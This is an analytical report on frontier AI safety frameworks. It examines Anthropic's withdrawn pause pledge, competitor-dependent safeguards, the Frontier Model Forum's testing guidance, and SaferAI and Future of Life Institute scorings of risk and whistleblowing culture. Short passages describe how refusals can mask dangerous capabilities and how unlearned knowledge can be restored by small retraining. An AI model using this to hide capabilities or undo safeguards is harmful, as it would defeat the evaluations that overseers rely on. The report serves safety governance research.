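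Anthropic also had a reason more directly related to safety culture. Williams and Freund explain that crossing a threshold under the old policy could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. Evaluators in such a company may feel pressure to find that a model falls just short. Separating the finding from these consequences could make it easier for them to report what they see, but it also means that reporting a crossed threshold leads to less action.

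The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. He concedes that people could easily think it was a binding promise. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, which is a fair criticism, since the company benefited from it.

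Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think it better than keeping a promise that the company would not honour. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall assessment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead, and a roadmap of safety goals against which it grades itself. Williams and Freund value both additions, but note that the company still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also expect a report admitting to unacceptable risk to cause much less alarm than a broken promise to pause.

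Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the promise in 2023, when no model was near the highest thresholds, so the written promise was never much evidence about its safety culture. Honoring it would have been very strong evidence. Removing the promise did not show that the culture had deteriorated, but outsiders lost a chance to learn how good it was.

Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. Paragraph IV commits a company not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds, and makes no exception for cases where competitors are reckless. Anthropic could reply that the text allows approaches to evolve and that it has explained its reasons. It could add that companies may define thresholds using any "relevant risk factors", which might include what competitors do. Both readings remain open because nobody has the job of deciding between them.

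### Four companies and their pledges

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its panel of seven AI researchers and governance specialists described a "moving goalpost" and said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally. One panel member, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies that once promised to release systems only with suitable safety measures now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

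The panel is not neutral. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Russell's description is also harsher than Anthropic's text, which keeps existing safeguards and adds reporting. But anyone can check the basic finding without relying on the panel's opinions, at least for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by comparing the old and new versions of their frameworks.

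The four companies had made some of the most demanding written promises, as they were among the six whose frameworks had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition in METR's comparison. A developer that never promised to pause can't weaken that promise, so counting withdrawn promises would favour companies such as Mistral, which has no framework.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several frameworks now tie a developer's safeguards to what others do. Stelling and colleagues describe different forms of this. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it may not apply once another company's model can do the same. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk a release adds to what competitors' models already pose. Under Anthropic's version 3.0, promises to delay depend on the state of the race:

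| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
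| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor has poor safeguards, yet this is the situation that worried Anthropic enough to rewrite the policy. After readers raised the issue, the company clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other cases. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing". A developer with a poor safety culture could write this as easily as one with a good safety culture.

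Both promises to delay also depend on the phrase "highly capable", which Anthropic has redefined twice since February. The original test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The July version also covers the case where AI tools speed up research while other factors slow it down. If progress would have fallen to half its former rate without AI tools, and the tools double it, overall progress continues at the old rate and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The company wants to detect a runaway acceleration, which would not be happening in this example. This is defensible, but it means that a model could double the speed of research without triggering either promise.

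A good argument for competitor clauses is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its customers move to a less careful rival. Stelling and colleagues note the Frontier Model Forum's warning that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. The clauses can also raise standards, as Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards might.

Promises that depend on what competitors do can lower standards for everyone without anybody breaking a promise. Suppose two developers, Calder and Marlow, each promise strong safeguards unless a competitor releases a similar model without them. Marlow decides that a small foreign developer's model is similar enough and drops an expensive safeguard. Calder then cites Marlow's release as grounds for dropping a safeguard too. An assessor who checks each company against its own framework finds that both complied, although both models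 are less safe than either company originally promised.

Competitor clauses also make compliance a poor guide to culture. A developer faces one of its sharpest conflicts between safety and speed when a competitor releases a dangerous model. If a clause suspends the promise at that point, an assessor has no commitment to test and can examine only the record of how the company made its decision. Anthropic's policy requires such a record. If an argument about competitors plays a major role in going ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also set out what the company knows about its competitors' safeguards and how that knowledge affected its judgement. An outsider could compare those claims with what the competitors had published at the time.

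## The Frontier Model Forum's reports

The Seoul commitments leave each company to choose its own tests, thresholds and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's reports describe how leading developers make these choices, in much more technical detail than NIST, ISO or the Seoul text. But the Forum gets its money and much of its expertise from the companies a reader would want to judge.

### Who runs the Forum and what it publishes

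The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their fees fund it, and a board of their representatives oversees its executive director, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Four of the six board members listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The Forum's revenue was only $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

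In its launch announcement, *Our purpose*, the Forum promised an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the director and the members' board, although outside experts contribute to some of its work, such as its biosafety meetings.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria touch on safety culture by requiring a company to provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Marlow, the invented developer that passes over staff who report problems, could produce a written procedure to show that a review *may* delay a release.

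By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs (short papers on a single subject), five longer technical reports, and five public comments on US government plans and draft guidance. The subjects include biological risk, computer security, AI agents and tests in several languages. No title mentions internal governance or safety culture.

### Detailed advice on testing models

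The most detailed of the technical reports, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes three ways to find out whether a model could help someone cause severe harm.

The cheapest assessment takes days and compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it probably poses no greater biological risk. A bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks and tests for a particular skill that experts think novices lack and would need for a serious attack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. A threat simulation is the most realistic and the most expensive. For example, one group of novices attempts a safe imitation of the steps in an attack with the model's help, another group attempts them without it, and the researchers compare their success rates.

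The advice on doing these tests well is specific enough for an outsider to use. Developers should test a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, because refusals can hide abilities that a determined attacker could still reach. They should also check that the test questions were not in the training data, and allow for better prompting techniques that users may discover after release. A developer that tested only the public version of its model and called it harmless because it refused to answer would be making a mistake the report clearly describes.

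*Frontier Mitigations* (2025) also describes how safeguards can fail. For instance, developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but a small amount of extra training may restore it. The report recommends testing safeguards separately and together, and notes that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. It acknowledges that in-house teams may have "blind spots due to organizational biases".

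Outside assessors can help with those blind spots. According to the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), they can repeat a developer's tests, apply their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. They can also review the whole argument from test results to the claim that a model is safe, looking for faults such as "selective use of supportive data". Such a review might reveal managers who accept only convenient evidence. But the Forum warns that the documents assessors read represent "intended designs rather than operational implementations", and says outside assessments do not replace a company's own governance.

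### How much danger is too much

The Forum is less specific about what developers should conclude from the tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* acknowledges at the end that it gives no detailed guidance on when a model's abilities are concerning enough to require more safeguards.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates two decisions. A developer first determines whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The second decision depends partly on whether the developer compares the risk with a fixed baseline, such as the situation in 2023, or counts only what its model adds to the risk from existing tools.

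The Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers, but it also points out that a moving one permits "risk creep". If every developer accepts any release that raises the existing risk by less than 10%, eight releases that each raise it by 9% would almost double it (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99) without anyone crossing the threshold. The six members took different approaches to the baseline in mid-2025, and the Forum called the choice an open question. It left the acceptable level of risk to public debate.

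*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies an emerging consensus on two dangers: models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can carry out whole attacks alone. It also gives the members' thresholds as of January 2026, each of which leaves something important for the developer to decide.

| Developer | Cyber threshold, shortened | What a tester would still need to know |
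|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | How much help is "material" |
| Anthropic | Ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks | How much enhancement is significant |
| Google DeepMind | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | How much help is sufficient, and how to estimate the harm |
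| Meta (first of three) | Automated break-in, from start to finish, to a company-sized network with best-practice protection | How often the model has to succeed |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | "Meaningful uplift" to a low-to-medium skilled person's ability to carry out highly disruptive attacks | How much help is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Removal of bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Which targets count as reasonably hardened |

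Meta's threshold is the easiest to test. Its examples of protection are up-to-date software and multi-factor login, so a tester could build such a network and see whether the model breaks in unaided. If the model did so repeatedly, Meta would struggle to argue that it was below the threshold. Amazon or Microsoft could accept a tester's results and still reply that the model's help was not "material" or "meaningful".

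The Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what "significant" means, that this may make companies hard to compare, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. A reader can therefore use its reports to judge how well a developer tested a model, but seldom to judge whether the developer should have released it.

### Who decides, and who may object

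*Frontier Mitigations* explicitly leaves out "organizational security, risk governance, and safety culture". This is reasonable for a report on technical safeguards, and it would matter little if the Forum covered these subjects properly elsewhere, but the Forum's fullest treatment of them is a two-page section of *Frontier Capability Assessments*. That section is still good evidence that the Forum pays some attention to conduct.

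The section describes several arrangements that a sound developer might have. One team builds the model and another assesses it. Reviewers challenge the assessors' methods. The assessors write down their scoring rules before they see any results, so nobody can adjust the rules afterwards. Someone other than the assessors makes the final decision, which lets technical experts consider safety without being directly subject to "project pressures". The decision-maker has the authority to stop a release and formally accepts any remaining risk.

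To see how much this section demands, suppose that Marlow's head of product supervises the evaluators, changes the scoring rules after a bad result and then approves the release. Marlow has disregarded nearly every arrangement in the section, but it has not contradicted the text:

- The Forum says that "most" developers keep the two teams separate, which allows for exceptions.
- Developers "may choose to" separate the assessors from the person who decides, and Marlow chose not to.
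- Some developers "may also at times choose" to fix their methods in advance, and the Forum adds that this is sometimes undesirable.
- The decision-maker "typically" has clear accountability and the authority to stop a release, and Marlow's head of product has both.

No single developer can violate these sentences, although a survey of the industry could prove some of them false. If the Forum had written that the person responsible for shipping a model should not control its safety tests, Marlow would have violated that rule.

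The section also gives evaluators no right to object to a release or appeal to the board, and it does not suggest recording their objections. The decision-maker has the standing to "balance competing organizational priorities", whereas the IAEA's definition of safety culture makes safety the overriding priority. Calder, the invented developer that delayed a launch because of an evaluator's finding, could follow every suggestion in the section, but so could Marlow if it reorganised its teams, even while it continued to pass over the people who reported problems.

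An earlier brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from November 2024, uses firmer language. It says that a framework "should" define clear thresholds, explain the reasons for them and describe how the company will test its models. On governance, it says only that a framework "may" list the company's commitments for ensuring that staff comply with the framework, "to the extent feasible" and where other documents do not already cover the subject.

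The brief also softens the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risk stays above the company's thresholds. In its summary, the Forum asks for a commitment to "pause development or deployment to the public". A company could satisfy that wording by withholding a dangerous model from customers while its engineers continued to train and use it.

In its 2024 brief, the Frontier Model Forum promised later briefs on governance, which might describe how companies make sure they follow their frameworks. When the Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it named "organizational structures and processes" as part of a core element of these frameworks, but the three further reports it announced were on thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. It published all three within four months. As of July 2026, its list of publications still had no brief on companies'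 internal processes.

### How concerns travel

The Forum has paid more attention to how warnings leave a company. *Frontier Mitigations* suggests that developers decide in advance when to alert government agencies and set up channels for outside security researchers to contact them. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between voluntary exchanges among companies and others, formal reports to an authority, and the work of containing an incident. It recommends that companies test their procedures for escalating incidents but does not cover how an employee can persuade a reluctant manager that there is an incident to escalate.

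The brief treats the sharing of near misses as voluntary. The Forum argues that requiring companies to report every anomaly could bury the serious cases and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. This is sensible, but near misses are also some of the best evidence about safety culture. Under voluntary sharing, if an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw the day before a launch and a manager tries to ignore it, the company decides whether to tell anyone outside.

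The Forum also warns in the brief that if definitions of an incident are ambiguous, each organisation will interpret them differently, which makes reports hard to compare and reduces confidence in the data. Terms such as "significant uplift" and "as appropriate" cause the same problem in the thresholds of the Forum's members and in the Forum's own advice on governance.

### What industry authors know and what they want

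The case for letting developers write this guidance is that they know things others don't. Few outsiders have tested an unreleased model with its safety restrictions reduced, or know how long a proper assessment takes. Companies may also tell each other things they would not publish. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has already led to concrete safety improvements, but it has given few details. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Forum explains in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that some of the material it plans to develop is too sensitive to release.

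The argument against relying on these reports is that members benefit from descriptions they already meet. The 2024 brief presents "a preliminary consensus among member firms", which is unlikely to include a practice that one of them rejects. Where members disagree, as they did on baselines, the Forum describes each position without choosing one. In *Third-Party Assessments*, the Forum says it is reporting current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards".

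As with NIST's framework, the newness of the field explains well why numbers are missing, but not why there is so little advice on conduct. Companies need no new science to record an evaluator's objection and who overruled it, and the members know best how their own release meetings went. They may have considered such matters confidential, or thought that each company should settle them for itself. Whatever the reason, the Forum shares the least of what it knows about conduct, where its members have the most to lose from a clear standard.

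This matters beyond the Forum because official bodies and other developers use its work. xAI, which is not a member, cites Forum practice. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it comments on draft NIST guidance, and its director testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. Two days after publishing its brief on incidents, it presented the same material at a NIST workshop. The brief recommends that those who will have to report incidents help define them. Their involvement would probably make the definitions more practical, but it would also give companies a say in what they must disclose.

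One advantage of industry authorship for an assessor is that Forum members cannot plausibly claim ignorance of their own advice. A small start-up that tests only the public version of its model may not know any better, but if a Forum member does the same shortly before an important launch, an assessor should ask who chose the test and whether anyone objected.

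## Scoring developers' published frameworks for risk culture

Two outside non-profits have scored frontier developers. SaferAI scored the text of twelve published safety frameworks and included three criteria on culture. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel to grade nine companies on a wider range of evidence, including how they had treated staff who spoke up. Five companies appear in both, so a reader can compare what each company promised about culture in its framework with evidence from other sources.

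### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework got 0% if it did not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a moderately detailed passage with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Saying that the company "may" do something earned less than saying that it will.

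One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas, and a second did it for governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency, and the team resolved most of its disagreements. For each of the 780 scores, it published its reasoning, a suggested improvement and, where it found one, a quotation, so readers can check the basis for a score. The team did not report how closely two people scoring the same framework separately would agree.

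The totals were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers deliberately set the benchmark above current practice, so these scores should not be read like exam marks. It is more useful to compare them with the 54% a company would get by copying the best passage on every criterion from the other frameworks. On governance alone, that company would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

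Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the governance gap is mostly a matter of adopting practices that other industries worked out long ago, such as using risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in any detail.

SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this involvement, and the published quotations make favouritism easier to spot. But even without favouritism, G42's framework was likely to cover what SaferAI looks for, because SaferAI helped write it.

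### Three criteria on culture

The three culture criteria are "tone from the top", "risk culture" and "speak-up culture". Their full titles sound like findings about a company, for example "The company has a strong risk culture". The checklists underneath concern the text:

- For tone from the top, the framework has to contain language that makes clear the company is strongly committed to managing the risks of its models.
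- For risk culture, it has to commit to building one or describe parts of one, such as risk training, safety drills and continuous updates of the framework.
- For speak-up culture, it has to set out clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees speak up when the company breaks its rules.

| Developer | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture combined | Whole framework |
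|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | 34% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | 16% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% | 24% |
| Nvidia | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 33% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
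| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 21% |

The total score in the last column shows almost nothing about culture, because the three culture criteria make up 10% of the governance score and therefore 2.5% of the total. Meta came fourth overall and last on culture. A culture score of 100% would have raised its total from 21% to about 23%.

### The sentences behind the scores

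No framework scored above 50% on tone from the top, and the sentences that earned 50% took little effort to write. xAI wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models, and described some of the dangers. Amazon said it aimed not to expose capabilities that could create severe risks. G42 wrote that its framework emphasises finding and reducing risks proactively. Meta got 10% for committing to advance the state of the art and release models "responsibly", but it gave no detail on the risks or how it would manage them.

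Anthropic's 50% score was based partly on a much stronger statement, its pause commitment, which it withdrew in February 2026. The assessment had closed by then, so the score applies to a text that is no longer in force.

Nvidia scored highest on risk culture, at 75%, while eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less. Nvidia's framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers. It also mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams to pick up early warning signs. Drills and interviews are activities, so an assessor could ask when the last drill took place and what changed afterwards.

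The two that scored 50% offered much less evidence. xAI wrote that it might survey employees on important future developments in AI. Such a survey could reveal a neglected risk, but not whether staff feel able to delay a release. Anthropic got its score for compulsory information security training, which helps prevent model theft but has little to do with how managers respond to a bad test result.

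Nvidia's lead also needs careful interpretation. METR notes that Nvidia's framework emphasises risks specific to particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophic ones, so its "risk-aware practices" may largely concern ordinary product faults. Nvidia is also not among the five companies that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Companies outside that group had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that either the leaders could learn from the others, or the others can write more ambitious frameworks because they face less pressure to carry them out.

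Scores ranged most widely on speak-up culture. Anthropic scored 90% for several commitments. Staff can anonymously tell its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, when they think the company has broken it. Anthropic also promised a policy that would protect against retaliation for reporting and send reports about the officer to board members. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations, which forbid criticising the company, in ways that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

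G42 also scored 90%, for anonymous reporting, clearly defined channels and a promise to deal with reports promptly. Microsoft got 75% for existing channels that offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI got 75% for whistleblower protections that cover reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In the study's score table, seven frameworks scored 10% or less (the text gives eight), and six of those seven scored 0%.

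Calder and Marlow, the two invented developers, share a reporting policy that promises at least as much as G42's framework does. If each copied the policy into its own framework, a consistent scorer would have to give both about 90%, and Marlow would look much better than most of the industry despite how it treats people who report problems.

### What the researchers say the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may manage risk better than its framework suggests, or may not follow its detailed commitments, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent audits. Their criteria also measure whether a framework contains a process, not how good the process is. A company could score well for promising an outside audit and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence.

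They defend the approach by arguing that a framework is supposed to make a company accountable, so it should include any practice that matters. This is a good argument for criteria such as thresholds for halting a release, which outsiders need to know in advance. It is weaker for culture. A company's retaliation policy usually applies to all staff and every kind of misconduct, so it naturally belongs in a code of conduct, and a framework on catastrophic risk may omit it for that reason.

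The company summaries distinguish less clearly between a company and what it publishes. They list a "relatively strong overall safety culture" among xAI's highlights and "weaker risk culture" among Meta's weaknesses. The evidence supports only the claim that xAI wrote more on the subject than most of its competitors. A customer who read xAI's summary without the chapter on limitations could easily take it as a finding about how xAI's staff behave.

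### A panel with wider evidence

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff compiled the evidence from company documents, research, benchmark results and press reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

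Seven outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. Unlike a fixed formula, this lets an expert give a serious incident the weight it deserves. But the grades are harder to check than SaferAI's scores because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Anthropic had the best overall result, 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, and Mistral had the worst, 0.33.

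The index's whistleblowing indicators are the most relevant to safety culture. One covers how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public. Another rates the policy's quality on 29 items, each scored from 0 to 10, drawn mainly from an ISO guideline, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblowing directive. A third, "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", covers what happened to people who spoke up, how the company used confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, and who left over safety.

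The best practice described for that third indicator is unusually demanding. A company should have at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. Both criteria require results at a specified level, which hardly anything in the standards documents does. The institute's evidence sheet lists no such survey for any of the nine companies, so the reviewers had to rely on incidents that became public.

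### Meta's policy and its non-disparagement agreement

Meta's case shows why the institute was right to separate a company's policy from its record. Meta's policy scored 4.7 out of 10, not far below the highest score, Anthropic's 5.7. Meta got full marks for listing forbidden forms of retaliation and for protecting people who report breaches of safety commitments, and it was the only company to get any marks for training staff in the reporting system. Part of the score is based on Meta's survey answers because the main policy is available only to the people it covers.

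Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, claiming that her memoir, *Careless People*, broke the agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer says that he cannot promote it either. The index also cites earlier Meta confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that the US National Labor Relations Board ruled illegal.

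The institute concludes that Meta's policy scores are "reasonable" but that the enforcement and other suppression of dissent undermine them. The reviewers gave Meta a D+ for governance and accountability. Wynn-Williams worked on public policy, so her case is only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat a researcher who reported a dangerous model. But the same kind of agreement could keep such a researcher quiet after leaving, and colleagues who watched the case would have reason to hesitate to speak up.

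A close reading of the policy did reveal the relevant gap. One of the 29 points is whether the policy explicitly states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic and Google scored 9 on this point, OpenAI scored 7 and Meta scored 0. The gap was not visible in the average of 4.7 because full marks for training and reporting channels offset it. A customer who wants to know whether former staff can warn the public should use the score for that point rather than the average.

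Other records in the index are harder to interpret. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination. A Google DeepMind engineer says the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, and Google disputes his account. An outsider cannot settle either case from press reports. The institute found no reported incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Its reviewers disagreed about whether to give any credit for that, and their disagreement was reasonable because Marlow's public record would also show no incidents.

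### The five companies in both assessments

The next table compares the two sets of results for the five companies that both non-profits covered. "Study" means SaferAI's scores for the framework texts, and "index" means the Future of Life Institute's 2026 results.

| Developer | Study, overall | Index, overall | Study, governance | Index, governance | Study, speak-up | Index, whistleblowing policy (of 10) |
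|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | 49% | B | 90% | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | 35% | C | 25% | 5.4 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | 15% | D+ | 0% | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | 12% | C- | 0% | 5.6 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | 16% | F | 75% | 1.0 |

A rank correlation puts a number on how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For five companies without ties, the formula is:

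rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 120

On overall scores, the study and the index rank the developers in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap third and fourth place. Each moves by one rank, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On governance, xAI is third in the study and last in the index, and the reverse is true of Google DeepMind. Each moves by two ranks, so the sum rises to 8 and the correlation falls to 0.6.

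The culture criteria cause all of that fall. Without them, Google DeepMind has about 10.4 of the remaining 90 governance points and xAI has about 10.0, a gap too small for their order to mean much. Meta stays ahead of both, and the correlation with the index's governance grades returns to 0.9. xAI got more than a third of its governance score from the three culture criteria, which carry a tenth of the weight.

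The two assessments hardly agree on speaking up, with a rank correlation of about 0.2. The study gave xAI 75% because its framework promises whistleblower protections. The institute looked for the details that make such a promise work, including how staff can report anonymously, how soon they get an answer and which forms of retaliation are forbidden. It found few, even when it included xAI's answers to an earlier survey.

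Google DeepMind's framework scored 0% because it contains nothing on speaking up, but Google's code of conduct offers several channels and forbids retaliation, and the company described more in its survey answers. OpenAI's framework scored 25%, partly because it did not commit to non-retaliation. OpenAI makes that commitment in a separate public policy, so the institute gave the company full marks on that point. An assessor who relied only on the frameworks would miss policies that both companies have elsewhere.

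### How little five companies can prove

If one of the two rankings were random, the correlation would be 0.9 or more about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders) and 0.6 or more 17.5% of the time. The second result is therefore quite compatible with no relationship between the study's governance scores and the index's grades.

The study scored frameworks from 2025, while the index used evidence up to June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's previous edition of the index, from December 2025, is closer in date to the study. In that edition, xAI was slightly ahead of Meta overall, and the two had the same grade for governance. With those results, the overall correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and the governance correlation rises from 0.6 to about 0.67, which makes them nearly equal.

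The evidence also differs between companies, since xAI was the only one of the five that did not answer the 2026 survey. The institute gives no points where it has no information, so part of the gap between xAI's score and the others' may reflect the missing answers rather than its policies. But the reviewers had other reasons for their low opinion of xAI, whose conduct has often not matched its documents.

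The two assessments are also not fully independent. The index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's reviewers give the grades. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of an earlier edition, reproduces the same three culture criteria with the same 10% weight. Leaving out the frameworks domain, which is one of six, would not change the order of the five companies, but the agreement between the overall rankings should still not be treated as one method confirming another.

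Even a higher correlation would not have settled the matter, because the index does not measure culture directly. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue" factors such as safety culture. Its reviewers did not interview staff or sit in on release decisions. They saw more than SaferAI did, but much of it was text that the companies had written about themselves.

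### What the documents do reveal

Published frameworks are most useful where they contain a promise that a single event could break. For example, a former employee could show that Anthropic had broken its promise on non-disparagement by producing a severance agreement with a gagging clause. An assessor could also check whether Nvidia's drills take place. But outsiders could not disprove xAI's statement that it seriously considers safety, whatever the company did. An assessor could compile a short checklist of the promises in all twelve frameworks that a single event could break.

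Comparing versions of a framework can also show what a developer has removed. OpenAI's first framework included safety drills, but the version that Stelling and colleagues scored did not. OpenAI may have kept the drills and stopped writing about them, and a reader who compares the two versions would know to ask the company whether it did.

The documents can show who makes the final decision when safety conflicts with a launch date. OpenAI's framework scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises on what to do next. Under the same framework, OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the group's participation. An assessor can then ask how often the leadership has done so, and for which releases.

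On the index's 29 points, none of the nine companies scored anything for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation ends, or for measuring whether its reporting system works. A company could measure this by, for example, counting retaliation cases and asking whether people who reported were satisfied. Some may do these things privately. A year of follow-up on each person who filed a report would have revealed the three missed promotions at Marlow. California now requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to staff who use it, so the existence of a channel will soon distinguish developers even less than it does today.

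## The same standards cited by developers with different records

The California law behind those reporting channels also requires developers to explain what they do with outside standards. Several have now written about the same standards, so readers can compare their claims and ask whether the developers that cite the most standards also behave better.

### What California asks about standards

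The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework.

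The clause doesn't specify which standards a developer must incorporate, or how much of them. A developer could answer that it reads the NIST framework once a year and adopts whatever seems useful. None of the other nine subjects is safety culture, though the ninth comes closest, covering internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its own processes.

A company that publishes no compliant framework, breaks its own framework or fails to report a serious incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

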